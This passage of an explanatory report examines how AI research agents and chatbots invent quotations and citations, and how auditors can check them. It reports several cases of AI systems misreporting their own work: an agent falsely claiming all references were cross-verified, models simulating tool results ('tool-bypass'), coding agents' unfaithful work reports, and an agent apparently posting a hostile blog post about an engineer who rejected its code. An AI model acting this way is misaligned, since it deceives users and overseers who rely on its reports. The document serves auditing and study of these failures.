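Something similar happened at the *New York Times*, which on 14 April 2026 quoted the Canadian Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats", according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. According to the editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and "rendered" the summary "as a quotation". A reader had apparently questioned the quotation on social media on 15 April, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. On 1 May the newspaper replaced the quotation with words from a speech Poilievre gave in April, in which he hadn't called the politicians turncoats.

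A support check can easily accept a false quotation because it compares meanings. For instance, Hirsch and colleagues told their annotators to search for paraphrases of a sentence's key terms, because an agent may have reworded its source. This is sensible for ordinary sentences, but rewording a quotation makes it false, and an annotator who finds a passage with the same meaning may still approve it.

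Searching for the exact words catches this kind of error. The checker picks an unusual run of five or six words from the quotation and looks for it in the full text of the source. The search should ignore differences in punctuation and line breaks, and the checker has to search separately for the parts on either side of an ellipsis. If nothing turns up, the checker searches the rest of the web and reads the closest passage in the source. In the Valmark example, a search for "always the first thing to go" would find nothing, while a search for "evening" would lead to the real sentence.

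Searching a source for the quoted words can miss a genuine quotation if it is a translation, comes from a recording without a transcript, or is in a part of the document the checker doesn't have. A false quotation can still match if the words on the page belong to another speaker or were copied from an AI-written article. So after finding a match, the checker still has to confirm who said the words and in what context.

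### False quotations in a book and a news article

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* came out on 12 May 2026, and within a week he had acknowledged that it contained false and misattributed quotations. The book attributed two quotations to *How Emotions Are Made* by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who told the *New York Times* that they "don't appear in the book and they are also wrong". An exact search of her book would therefore find no match for either quotation.

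Another quotation, from the data journalist Meredith Broussard, was real but came from a radio interview, not the book Rosenbaum credited, so a search could find it only by looking beyond the book. A third, from the philosopher Lee McIntyre, contained several invented words, so only part of it would match the original. McIntyre said it didn't misrepresent his views, and a check on meaning might well have passed it.

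Rosenbaum said he had marked the information that came from AI and sent it to a fact-checker, but this didn't catch all the errors. Kyle Orland of Ars Technica suggested this could be because fact-checkers are used to assuming that writers have copied direct quotations word for word.

Ars Technica, a technology news site, had made the same kind of error three months earlier. On 13 February 2026 it published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent, which then apparently published a hostile post about him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words the article attributed to him. Two days later, Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) retracted the article and confirmed that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

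These quotations may have started as a paraphrase. In *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, Dupré gives the account of the reporter, Benj Edwards, who was ill at the time. Edwards said he had tried to extract exact quotations with an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. When the tool failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with "a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words".

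But Shambaugh's blog blocks AI scrapers, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Techdirt concludes that the block stopped the first tool and that ChatGPT then made up the quotations. Edwards's account is plausible if he pasted the blog post into ChatGPT, but if he gave it only a link that it couldn't open, ChatGPT had nothing to paraphrase. Searching the blog for the quoted words would have exposed the error before publication.

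No good evidence links any of these false quotations to a deep research agent. Edwards used a tool built on a programming agent and then a chatbot. Rosenbaum named ChatGPT and Claude, which both offer research modes, but didn't specify in his statement which functions he had used. The *New York Times* note mentions only an AI tool. Deep research agents could make the same mistake, since they run on similar models and condense more material. But these cases can't show how often that happens. The cases came to light because journalists or readers checked the words or the quoted people objected, and a false quotation in an obscure report might never get that attention.

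### How common are they?

Nobody seems to have published a rate for invented quotations in deep research reports, although a specialist benchmark could include one. The nearest figures count wrong names and invented numbers together with every other kind of mismatch between a claim and its source. *Deep FinResearch Bench* reports that readers can't verify 10 to 20% of claims from the cited sources, and gives hallucination as the most common reason. In *ReportBench*, 21% of the cited statements from OpenAI's agent and 27% of those from Google's didn't match their sources.

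Invented quotations should be among the easiest errors to count. A program could search for every quoted passage in the pages the agent had read, and people would then check only the passages it couldn't find. The sample would have to be large, since a true rate of about 1% could still produce no invented quotations among 300. Auditors should also give the number of quotations per report. If 2% of quotations were invented and the errors were independent, a report with 20 quotations would have about a one in three chance of containing at least one.

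## Can a report's account of its own search be believed?

A report's account of its own search deserves less trust than most of its other claims because it usually comes without a link. A reader who has only the report can sometimes prove the account false but can hardly ever confirm it.

In one FINDER task, the user asked for a report on AI-based psychological counselling that drew only on original research papers published in top journals since 2020. The agent, which the OPPO team doesn't name, delivered a well-organised report with 24 references and stated that "all references have been cross-verified and meet the specified requirements". According to *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, several links didn't open or led to nonexistent entries in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. Some of the other references, including "Is AI the Future of Mental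 Healthcare?", were real but were reviews or commentaries, which the user had explicitly excluded.

The commentaries are stronger evidence than the dead links, because anyone can open a commentary and see that it isn't original research. The OPPO team lists three identifiers that failed but doesn't explain how it tested them, and some of its other verdicts on links are doubtful.

The agent's statement makes one claim about the references and another about its own work. The first is false, because some of the references didn't meet the requirements. The agent may still have done some checking. The finished report would look the same whether the agent opened every page and mistook a commentary for a study, or opened none and wrote the statement because reports of this kind often include one.

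### What an auditor looks for in the trajectory

Suppose the report on rural libraries ends with this note:

> The agent searched three library databases. All sources were checked. No later survey of rural opening hours exists.

To test a claim that the agent searched certain databases, an auditor looks in the trajectory for a query sent to each database and a response from it. A general web search that includes a database's name doesn't count, because it covers only what the search engine has indexed from that database.

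The claim that the agent checked all its sources needs more evidence. For each source, the trajectory should show that the agent opened the page and then compared it with the sentence in the report or with the user's requirements. If the agent opened only 17 of 24 sources, the claim is false, even if the other seven are good.

The trajectory can show whether the agent looked for a later survey, but it can't by itself establish that none exists. If every query included "2024", the agent never really searched for a later survey, and even "we found none" would be misleading.

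*RIDAR* (2026), which presents a system for monitoring autonomous research agents, lists several audit questions. One is whether words such as "all", "verified" and "exhaustive" cover only what the records show. Another is whether the agent searched specifically to check each claim that something is the "first" or "only" one of its kind. The list also covers omissions, such as not reporting that a run ended early or leaving out a doubt the agent had noted.

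Proving that an agent didn't do something requires the whole log. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes an auditing system that checks every recorded tool call before concluding that an agent never used a particular tool. The system's ordinary log search returns 20 matches by default, and the paper warns that an empty search or a truncated view doesn't show that something is absent from the unexamined parts of the log. Even the whole log may not show whether an agent checked a source, because the agent could have reread text it had already fetched without making a new call.

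### When the trajectory is misleading too

The text in a trajectory can include results that no tool produced. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes "tool-bypass", in which a model writes a simulated result instead of calling the tool. A simulated list of database hits can look just like a real one. Auditors should therefore rely on the call records that the software creates, and treat the model's notes as claims to test.

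In systems with several agents, a false account can also spread from one agent to another. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* that later steps in a trajectory often treat earlier claims as settled facts. Suppose a worker agent reports a comprehensive search that it never ran, and the main agent accepts this without checking the worker's tool calls. If the claim then reached the final report, the main agent would only be repeating its notes.

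Even a real tool result can mislead both the agent and the auditor. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), a user asks how many documents in an archive are dated 1920. The search matches 4,772 documents but lists only 20, and the assistant answers that the archive contains exactly 20. Three model judges rejected this answer when the tool's output included a line saying that 4,752 more documents matched. Without that line, a judge has only a list of 20 documents and an answer of 20, which are consistent. To catch the error, the auditor would have to run the search again or know that the tool shows only 20 results at a time.

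Ordinary users can rarely check a report's account of its search. Some products display part of the agent's activity while it works, and most list sources, but a list doesn't show that the agent read them. DeepTRACE found that some listed sources don't support any statement in the answer. A user can open the sources and find faults in them, as the OPPO team did, but can't see which ones the agent opened or what it got back.

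### A PubMed search with 114 results

Systematic reviews, which try to find and assess all the studies on a question, report how many records the search returned and how many the reviewers excluded. Agents can produce the same kind of numbers. In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection*, researchers gave ChatGPT's agent a search string about AI in dental implantology and told it to screen PubMed for articles from 2020 to 2025. Two of the researchers searched PubMed with the same keywords on the same day, 6 May 2025.

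The agent reported 114 records, while the researchers found 124. PubMed should return nearly the same number for the same query on the same day, so the agent may have changed the query or the filters, searched the web for PubMed pages instead of using PubMed's own search, or made the number up. The paper includes neither a log of the agent's queries nor a list of the 114 records, so readers can't tell which happened.

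The researchers nevertheless treat the number as a measurement. They write that the agent missed about 8% of the articles, based on the difference between 114 and 124. This follows only if the agent really retrieved 114 records and all of them were among the 124.

The final list is easier to check. The researchers considered 23 articles eligible, and the agent listed 11 real ones, a recall of 47.8%. That figure may be too high. The researchers judged one of the 11 ineligible because it mentioned AI only in its introduction, and without it, recall is 43%. The paper's topic-by-topic account also mentions 17 articles that the agent missed, rather than the 12 implied by the totals. If the agent found 11 and missed 17, its recall was 39%.

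The paper also reports an accuracy of 88.7%, but a reviewer who rejected every article would have scored 81%, because 101 of the 124 articles were ineligible.

The agent reported finding no studies that applied AI directly to the surface properties of implants, and the manual search didn't find any either. But the agent missed seven articles on implant recognition. The two sections of the report looked equally well researched, so a reader couldn't have known which one was nearly complete.

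A correct search string in a report doesn't prove that the agent ran the search. According to *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review of tools for keeping medical guidelines up to date, language models can write search syntax but can't yet run searches or screen studies reliably enough for systematic reviews.

### How often do agents overstate their work?

There is little direct evidence on deep research agents, and most of it consists of individual cases like these. They show that agents can give false accounts of their searches, but not how often they do.

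In the OPPO study, 8.72% of failures fell under "verification mechanism failure", the category that includes the counselling report. The figure is broader than a count of false claims of checking, because the category also covers reports whose agents failed to check their sources but never claimed to have checked them.

Wang and colleagues examined 2,790 trajectories from two agent frameworks running on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found at least one harmful error in 67.7% of them. They counted any mistaken or unsupported judgment that affected the path to the answer, so a false claim about searching would be only one kind of error. The tasks came from question-answering benchmarks, which don't require long reports. But 36.9% of the successful trajectories also contained errors, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent worked carefully.

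The closest direct measurement of how often agents misreport their own work comes from programming. Coding agents usually finish a task with a short report on what they did, and *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) compares such reports with the work itself. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. For example, one agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but the code used a "Load more" button.

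This rate doesn't transfer to research reports because the tasks and claims are different. But the study suggests that automated checks can help when the auditor has access to the work. Its detector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60% for a simpler method, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

### How much does an empty search prove?

Suppose that, before the agent searches, there is a 50% chance that a later survey of rural libraries exists. If it exists, the search has a 60% chance of finding it. The agent finds nothing.

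Suppose a later survey exists for 50 of 100 questions like this, and the agent finds 30 of those surveys and misses 20. It then finds nothing for 70 questions, the 20 where it missed a survey and the 50 where none exists. When the agent finds nothing, the probability that a survey exists falls from 50% to 29%, which is still far too high to write "no later survey exists".

In general, if $p$ is the probability that the study exists and $s$ is the probability that the search finds it if it does, then

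$$P(\text{exists} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $s = 0.6$, this gives $0.2/0.7 \approx 0.29$. With $s = 0.95$, it gives $0.025/0.525 \approx 0.05$.

The starting probability matters as well. In a busy field, the chance that somebody has already done the study might be 90%, and an empty search with $s = 0.6$ lowers it only to 78%. People tend to ask about new ideas in busy fields, so this is often the realistic case.

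A trajectory with a suitable query and no relevant result is enough to support "we found none", but "none exists" also requires a good estimate of $s$ and some idea of $p$. An agent searching the open web rarely has a good estimate of either, so it can usually only honestly report that its search found nothing.

Running more searches helps only if they would miss different things. If a survey has a 50% chance of existing, and each of two independent searches has a 60% chance of finding it if it does, the probability that it exists falls to 29% after the first search finds nothing and to 14% after the second. But if the second search uses the same engine and nearly the same words, it will probably miss the survey if the first one did, and the probability will stay close to 29%.

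The value of $s$ also depends on what the agent does with its search results. The survey has to appear in the results, and the agent has to open it or recognise it from the snippet and understand that it answers the question. If the chances of these three steps are 85%, 80% and 90%, the overall chance is about 61%, even though each step is likely to succeed.

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, measured searching and opening papers separately on 540 questions that each had a target paper. They added the target papers to a fixed search environment, so the agents had a better chance of finding them than they might on the open web. With keyword search, the agent tried to open the target paper on 191 questions, or 35%. In a setup that pushed it to read first, the agent made 27.4% more search calls but tried to open the target on only 199 questions. A claim of "over 60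 searches" in a report is therefore weak evidence of how many relevant papers the agent examined.

### How much of the literature do agents find?

Measuring recall is hard because it requires a list of everything the agent should have found. *ReportBench*, by researchers at ByteDance, takes such lists from published survey articles, in which specialists review the research on a topic.

The researchers collected 678 peer-reviewed surveys submitted to a large preprint archive since 2020 and extracted their reference lists. They had a language model read each survey and write prompts for which that survey would be the ideal answer. Some prompts were a single sentence, while others described the topic and methods in detail. Each included a cut-off date, so that agents wouldn't cite papers that appeared after the survey. During testing, some models ignored the date and found the original survey,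 so the researchers added an explicit ban on citing it.

The final benchmark has 100 prompts. A program collects the links from each report, opens the pages and extracts the titles of any scholarly articles. It then compares these titles with the survey's references, which averaged 153. The table shows results from July 2025. The last column, which isn't from the paper, divides the number of references in the report by 153. This is roughly the highest recall the report could have, if every reference were on the survey's list.

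| System | References per report | Share on the survey's list | Recall | Rough limit on recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 9.9 | 38.5% | 3.3% | 6% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 32.4 | 14.5% | 3.6% | 21% |
| o3 with search | 12.3 | 29.9% | 3.1% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.3 | 26.9% | 1.0% | 3% |

OpenAI's agent had a recall of 3.3%, but it cited only about ten sources per report, so it couldn't have scored much above 6%. Google's agent cited more than three times as many sources, so it could have scored far higher, but it found hardly any more of the papers on the list.

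OpenAI's agent ran on o3, and the researchers also tested o3 alone, limited to five tool calls. Its recall was almost the same as the agent's. In this test, the agent's longer process produced many more cited statements (88 per report, against 16 for o3 alone) without covering much more of the literature.

These figures measure which papers the agents cited, and the agents may have found others and left them out. A survey's reference list is also only one possible answer, since two specialists writing about the same topic would choose different papers. The researchers recommend treating recall as a secondary measure because many of the references support the same points. The results are good evidence that these reports are nowhere near complete bibliographies, but they don't measure how likely an agent is to find a particular study it is looking for.

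Tests based on systematic reviews come closer to that because the reviewers aim to include every eligible study. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* (2025) found three studies that measured how well generative AI tools find studies for such reviews. Recall ranged from 4% to 32% and averaged 13%. Those tools predate the current agents, so the figures mainly show how earlier tools performed.

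*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions?* uses about 9,110 questions to compare the conclusions of eight newer models and research agents with those of systematic reviews. It breaks the conclusions into individual facts and measures how many of the reviews' facts the agent includes. The researchers controlled the agents' web access so that they couldn't look up the answers, and report that factual quality was low. This kind of recall is different from finding the right studies, because an agent can find the right study and still miss a fact.

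*Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025), a study of academic surveys, had a similar result. It rated the agents from Google and OpenAI below average at identifying the more valuable papers, even though they seemed to go through many relevant sources. The paper covers few reports and recommends a larger study.

### Are expert searches complete?

Even a search by specialists can miss many relevant studies. *BibliZap* describes a citation search tool, which starts from relevant papers and looks for the papers they cite and later papers that cite them. Its developers reran the PubMed queries from 66 published systematic reviews and found, on average, 75% of the studies the reviews had included. Adding the tool's top 500 results raised the average to 91%, and adding all of its results raised it to 97%.

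The next table uses these recall figures as values of $s$ and assumes a 50% chance that the study exists before the search.

| Search | Recall | Chance that the study exists after an empty search |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier generative AI tools, average of three studies | 13% | 47% |
| ChatGPT's agent in the dental study | 48% | 34% |
| PubMed queries from systematic reviews | 75% | 20% |
| PubMed queries plus 500 citation search results | 91% | 8% |
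| PubMed queries plus all citation search results | 97% | 3% |

An empty result from the earlier AI tools is very weak evidence that no study exists. The most thorough search gives much better grounds for writing that none exists, but it takes much more work. A reviewer had to screen a median of 1,889 articles per review with the PubMed queries alone, and 8,422 with the full citation search.

The real chances are probably higher than those in the last column. Researchers can only calculate recall for studies that somebody has found, so the figures leave out any study that every search missed. An obscure report or a paper in another language is also harder to find than the average study in a systematic review. If the user wants to know whether anyone has ever tried an unusual idea, the relevant study may well be one of these harder-to-find ones.

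A search with low recall can still be good evidence that no large literature exists. Suppose there are 153 relevant papers and the agent has only a 3.3% chance of finding each one. If those chances are independent, the probability of missing all 153 is about 0.6%. An agent that searches properly and finds nothing is therefore unlikely to have missed a whole field, but it could easily have missed a single paper.

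### What should a search statement contain?

Systematic reviewers have a standard for describing their searches, called PRISMA. Its 2020 checklist, reproduced in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), requires reviewers to name every database, website and other source they searched, with the date of the last search. They must also give their full search strategies, including filters and limits, and explain how they selected studies and which automated tools they used.

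*PRISMA-LLM* (2026) proposes a version of PRISMA for reviews that use language models. Its analysis of 888 papers on automating systematic reviews found that researchers inconsistently report the information needed for an audit.

A deep research agent's account of its search should also list the pages that failed to open, because one of them could contain the study the agent didn't find. It should also explain why the search stopped. An agent that stopped because its last ten queries produced nothing new has better grounds for claiming that no such study exists than one that reached a spending limit while it was still finding relevant results.

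For the invented report on rural libraries, an honest statement might look like this:

> On 3 March 2026, the agent sent 14 queries to a web search engine and 3 to the Northern Library Association's website (full list attached). It opened 22 pages, but another 6 failed to open, including Valmark's survey, so the 38% figure comes from a newspaper article. The agent stopped at its limit of 45 actions, while new results were still appearing. No query targeted surveys published after 2024.

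This is more useful than "all sources were checked", though much less impressive. The reader knows to look for Valmark's original survey and search for later ones. An auditor can also compare each number with the trajectory.

Some published reviews that used AI already disclose much of this. *Multicomponent nursing interventions and frailty-related outcomes in older adults* reports that a research agent supported its database searches, and it provides the search strings and record counts in supplementary files. *Patient-Specific Implant Design*, a review in which AI systems screened the studies, went further by fixing its protocol before the search, dating every departure from it and using a script to check the counts.

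A model that writes the account of its own search can get the numbers wrong, as it can with any other figure. A script that counts queries and failed pages directly from the log avoids that problem. The counts don't show whether the queries were any good, so the reader still needs to see the queries themselves.

Publishing the queries lets others repeat the search, though this doesn't always work. *BibliZap* started with 70 systematic reviews and had to drop four because their published PubMed queries returned no results when rerun.

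## Have such errors reached published documents?

Governments, a European agency and large consultancies have published reports with invented or badly garbled references, and thousands of peer-reviewed medical papers cite studies that don't exist. But investigators have traced few of these errors to a deep research agent. The evidence usually indicates that the authors used an AI tool, but not which tool or which of its functions, as with the false quotations in Steven Rosenbaum's book.

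### Missing studies in a White House health report

On 22 May 2025, a US government commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic disease in children. A week later, NOTUS reported in *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* that seven of the cited sources didn't appear to exist.

The reporters checked the references in ways any reader could, by looking up the papers in the journals' tables of contents, searching for the exact titles and writing to the named authors. One reference listed a study of teenagers' anxiety in a particular issue of *JAMA Pediatrics*. The issue contained no such paper, the DOI didn't work, and the supposed first author, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, said she hadn't written it. The reference was easy to believe because Keyes does study this subject.

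*How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report* (Tuquero, 2025) counts four nonexistent papers and three real ones that the MAHA report misrepresented. It may be counting only the examples that NOTUS described in detail, which were four missing papers and three misread ones. According to NOTUS, the government later removed seven references to nonexistent sources, which fits the higher count of nonexistent papers.

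The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues", but that doesn't fit the corrections, which Tuquero compared with the original text. The report had cited the nonexistent anxiety study for the claim that 20 to 25% of adolescents had anxiety symptoms and 15 to 20% had depressive ones. The new source gives 21% and 17%, so the claim was roughly right. The report had also claimed that doctors overprescribed drugs in 25 to 40% of mild asthma cases, but the updated version dropped those figures.

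### What the "oaicite" markers show

The *Washington Post* found that some web addresses in the White House's MAHA report included the string "oaicite", which it called a definitive sign of AI use. Its story, reprinted in the Daily Herald as *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, reported that at least 37 of the 522 footnotes appeared more than once and at least 21 links were dead.

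ChatGPT users had already complained about the string in *Why is ChatGPT adding content references?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. They described finding it at the end of scripts and in answers that used web search. In another thread, *Citation markers are added as code, in code examples*, a user had asked ChatGPT about the string and got the reply that it was an internal citation marker, which the software normally replaces with a proper citation. A model's explanation of its own software is weak evidence, but this one fits what the users saw.

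The markers are therefore good evidence that somebody copied material from ChatGPT into the report. ChatGPT already offered deep research by then, but users had seen the same markers in ordinary chats, so the markers don't show which function that person used.

A marker also doesn't mean the source is fake. One was attached to a baby formula story from Wirecutter, the *New York Times*'s product review site. Neither NOTUS nor the *Post* connects a marker to any of the invented papers. If ChatGPT writes these markers mainly when it has retrieved a page, a reference with a marker could be more likely to be real than one without.

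The number of markers is uncertain too. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (George, 2026) attributes a count of "dozens" to the *Post*, but the reprinted story says only "some". The White House removed markers from the online file the day the story came out. Its press secretary referred the question of AI use to the health department, which didn't reply to Tuquero.

### Broken links at the EU's cybersecurity agency

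ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes a yearly overview of cyberattacks and the groups behind them. In *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues (2025) say they cite primary sources in footnotes wherever possible to support the agency's analysis. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, found that many of the links in this report and another from the following month didn't work.

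In one of the two reports, 26 of 492 footnotes (about 5%) were wrong, according to heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, which cites the magazine *Der Spiegel*. Some of these may have been stale links, but that is a less likely explanation for one address, which supposedly led to a Microsoft page about a Russian hacking group. The address included the name "APT29", but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. A model that generated the address from the subject could easily have used the more common name.

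ENISA admitted "deficiencies", blamed human error and said that it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions". This explanation is plausible, because a model that polishes a text may also retype its footnotes, and changing one word in a web address is enough to break the link. An editing tool can also add a source. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, says that an AI app inserted a fake citation while he was using it to polish a paper. The citation got past several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it.

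If ENISA's account is right, some of the 26 footnotes may have started as correct links, and a research agent may not have been involved. Checking this would require the drafts from before the AI edits. According to George, ENISA has since corrected some of the links in a revised version.

### South Africa withdraws its AI policy

South Africa's government withdrew its draft national AI policy 17 days after publishing it, Bhattacharya reports in *Five times AI hallucinations embarrassed governments*. Journalists had found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that the drafters had included AI-generated citations without checking them properly, and promised consequences for those responsible.

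In the statement, the minister attributed the errors to AI but didn't name a tool. The Next Web reports that the chair of the parliamentary committee suggested that the department "skip using ChatGPT this time". The remark was a joke about the redraft and is poor evidence that the drafters used ChatGPT.

### How many of KPMG's citations were wrong?

In October 2025 the consultancy KPMG published *Total Experience*, a report on how companies use agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) to serve customers. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* concludes that only five of the KPMG report's 45 citations accurately point to real sources.

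GPTZero sells software that detects AI-written text and flawed citations, and its article recommends this software, so the company benefits from finding many errors. It also acknowledges that its citation checker raises more false alarms than its text detector, because the checker flags anything it can't verify online. However, the *Financial Times* verified the main findings, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*. The Decoder reports that the organisations named in the findings disputed KPMG's claims about them, and that KPMG removed the report from several websites.

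GPTZero counted five of the 45 citations as accurate. For 28 of the others, it found a probable match with a different title, author or date, and it considered the remaining 12 too vague to judge. KPMG's endnotes had no web addresses, and a person might well shorten the title of a press release. GPTZero argues that people wouldn't do this so consistently, or put the topic of an article where its author should be. GPTZero's own notes also mention a wrong author or year for three of the five citations it counted as accurate.

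GPTZero also judged whether each source it could match supported KPMG's claim. The next table combines those judgments with its verdicts on the citations.

| GPTZero's verdict on the citation | Citations | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exists | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure | 12 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucination | 16 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Unable to determine | 12 | Not judged | Not judged | Not judged |

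Six of the 16 "hallucinations" lead to a source that fully supports the claim, compared with only one of the five accurate citations. The numbers are small and some of the labels are debatable. For example, GPTZero marked one source down to partial support because it was of poor quality, which is a separate issue from whether it supports the claim. Still, the count of five accurate citations out of 45 is a poor guide to how many of KPMG's claims had evidence behind them.

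The unsupported claims are more serious than the altered titles. KPMG cited a Microsoft customer story about the telecoms company KPN as an example of AI agents, but the "agents" in the story are people. It also cited a Japanese railway company's 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

GPTZero suspects that somebody asked an AI research tool for examples of agentic AI and that the tool exaggerated what it found to match the request. Of the cases here, this one looks most like the work of a deep research agent. But GPTZero inferred the tool's use from the errors, and a chatbot with search could have made the same errors.

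Trade publications have already repeated the KPMG report's statistic that 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority, although a similar figure in KPMG's own survey from the same month was 71%. GPTZero also shows ChatGPT and Gemini citing the report.

Deloitte, another consultancy, refunded the Australian government in 2025 after AI-generated content got into a taxpayer-funded report, according to Page (2026) in *KPMG's AI report turns into a demo of AI hallucinations*. The content, as described, could have come from either a chatbot or a research agent.

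### Invented references in medical papers

The MAHA, ENISA, South African and KPMG reports made the news because of their errors, so they can't show how common the problem is, but audits of whole archives can. For *Fabricated citations*, a letter published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta searched about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026.

Their program compared the title of every reference that had a PubMed number with the title registered under that number. If the titles differed, a language model screened out harmless differences such as abbreviations. The program then searched four databases, including Google Scholar, for the remaining titles and classed a reference as fabricated if none of the databases had its title.

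The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, out of 97.1 million references checked. The rate rose from about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. By then, one paper in 277 had at least one.

Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, which Fortune (2026) takes as a sign that the authors usually didn't intend to deceive. In one extreme case, 18 of the 30 references checked in a urology paper were fabricated, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Publishers had not responded in 98.4% of cases by the time of the audit.

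Three reviewers examined a sample of 500 entries and found that 91% of the references the program flagged as fabricated really were. Topaz and colleagues didn't measure how many fabricated references it missed. That number could be large, because the audit excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed number. Most of these were websites, books and similar sources, but an invented paper has no PubMed number either, so the program could catch one only if its reference carried another paper's number.

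### A much higher estimate from the same archive

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by searching for titles. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four archives against large bibliographic databases and Google Scholar.

Some real references always fail such a search because of misspellings or gaps in the databases. The researchers therefore measured how many failed before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and counted only later failures above that level as hallucinated. This gives an estimate for each archive but does not determine whether any particular reference is invented.

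| Archive | Main fields | Share of references hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |

For all four archives together, the estimate for 2025 is 146,932, assuming that the trend to August continued.

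The PubMed Central estimate for one month is about twice the *Lancet* audit's count for three years. It equals 270 per 100,000 references. The audit's rate for the last quarter of 2025 was about 13 per 100,000, assuming papers then had the average of 39 checkable references. The audit left out references without a PubMed number, which could explain much of this twentyfold gap.

The higher estimate may be too high, because it includes anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use, which supports their explanation. The *Lancet* figure is best treated as a rough minimum.

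Peer review seems to remove few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

They also suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed to the steep rise that began in mid-2024. Deep research agents can't have started the rise, since the best-known ones didn't exist yet. They could have added to it later, but neither audit identifies which tools authors used.

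### Why these rates can't be compared with those of agents

The *Lancet* audit's total works out to about 4 fabricated references per 100,000. Rao and colleagues estimated that 3 to 13% of the web addresses from the systems they tested had probably never existed, which is roughly 700 to 3,000 times the audit's rate. This difference does not show that agents are that much less reliable than scientists, or that authors catch nearly all of their tools' fabrications.

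The two percentages have different denominators. Rao and colleagues divided by addresses that AI systems had produced, before anyone edited them. The *Lancet* audit divided by all the references it could check, and people found most of those without AI. If $a$ is the share of published references that come from AI, $h$ is the share of AI references that are invented, and $k$ is the share of invented ones that authors and editors fail to remove, then the rate of AI inventions in print is

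$$r = a \times h \times k$$

Suppose 1% of references come from AI, 4% of those are invented, and 10% of the invented ones remain after editing. The published rate is then 4 per 100,000. It is also 4 per 100,000 if 0.1% come from AI, 8% of those are invented, and 50% of the invented ones remain. The published rate is the same even though the tool in the second example invents references twice as often and authors catch a much smaller share of them. The real calculation is harder because paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) also invent references, and because the *Lancet* audit counted papers while Rao and colleagues counted web addresses.

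The shares in the official reports, such as 5% for ENISA and at least 9% for South Africa, can't fill the gap either, because those documents drew attention for their errors. A fair comparison would need published reports whose authors used a deep research agent, sampled without regard to errors, and the agent's original draft of each.

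## Why does an agent that can search still invent sources and claims?

Search gives an agent pages to copy from, but the model can still write a web address or a fact from its parameters, or complete a finding it has only partly read with a likely number. The five main explanations apply to different errors.

Links to pages that never existed are the easiest to explain, because a model that writes web addresses as ordinary text will sometimes write false ones. When a link works but the page doesn't support the claim, the explanations with the best evidence are that models sometimes choose a source because its wording resembles the claim, and that they lose track of which fact came from which page. Grading that rewards complete reports probably adds to the problem, but there is hardly any direct evidence of this for research agents.

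### Addresses written piece by piece

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each largely by how well it follows the text so far. It can therefore produce a web address in which every token is plausible but the page does not exist.

Better training on text doesn't fully solve this, according to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They compare writing a true statement with an easier task, which is sorting a list in which half the statements are true and half are plausible but false. For a model that has only been through its first stage of training, on a large body of text, they derive an approximate rule:

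$$\text{error rate in writing} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{error rate in sorting}$$

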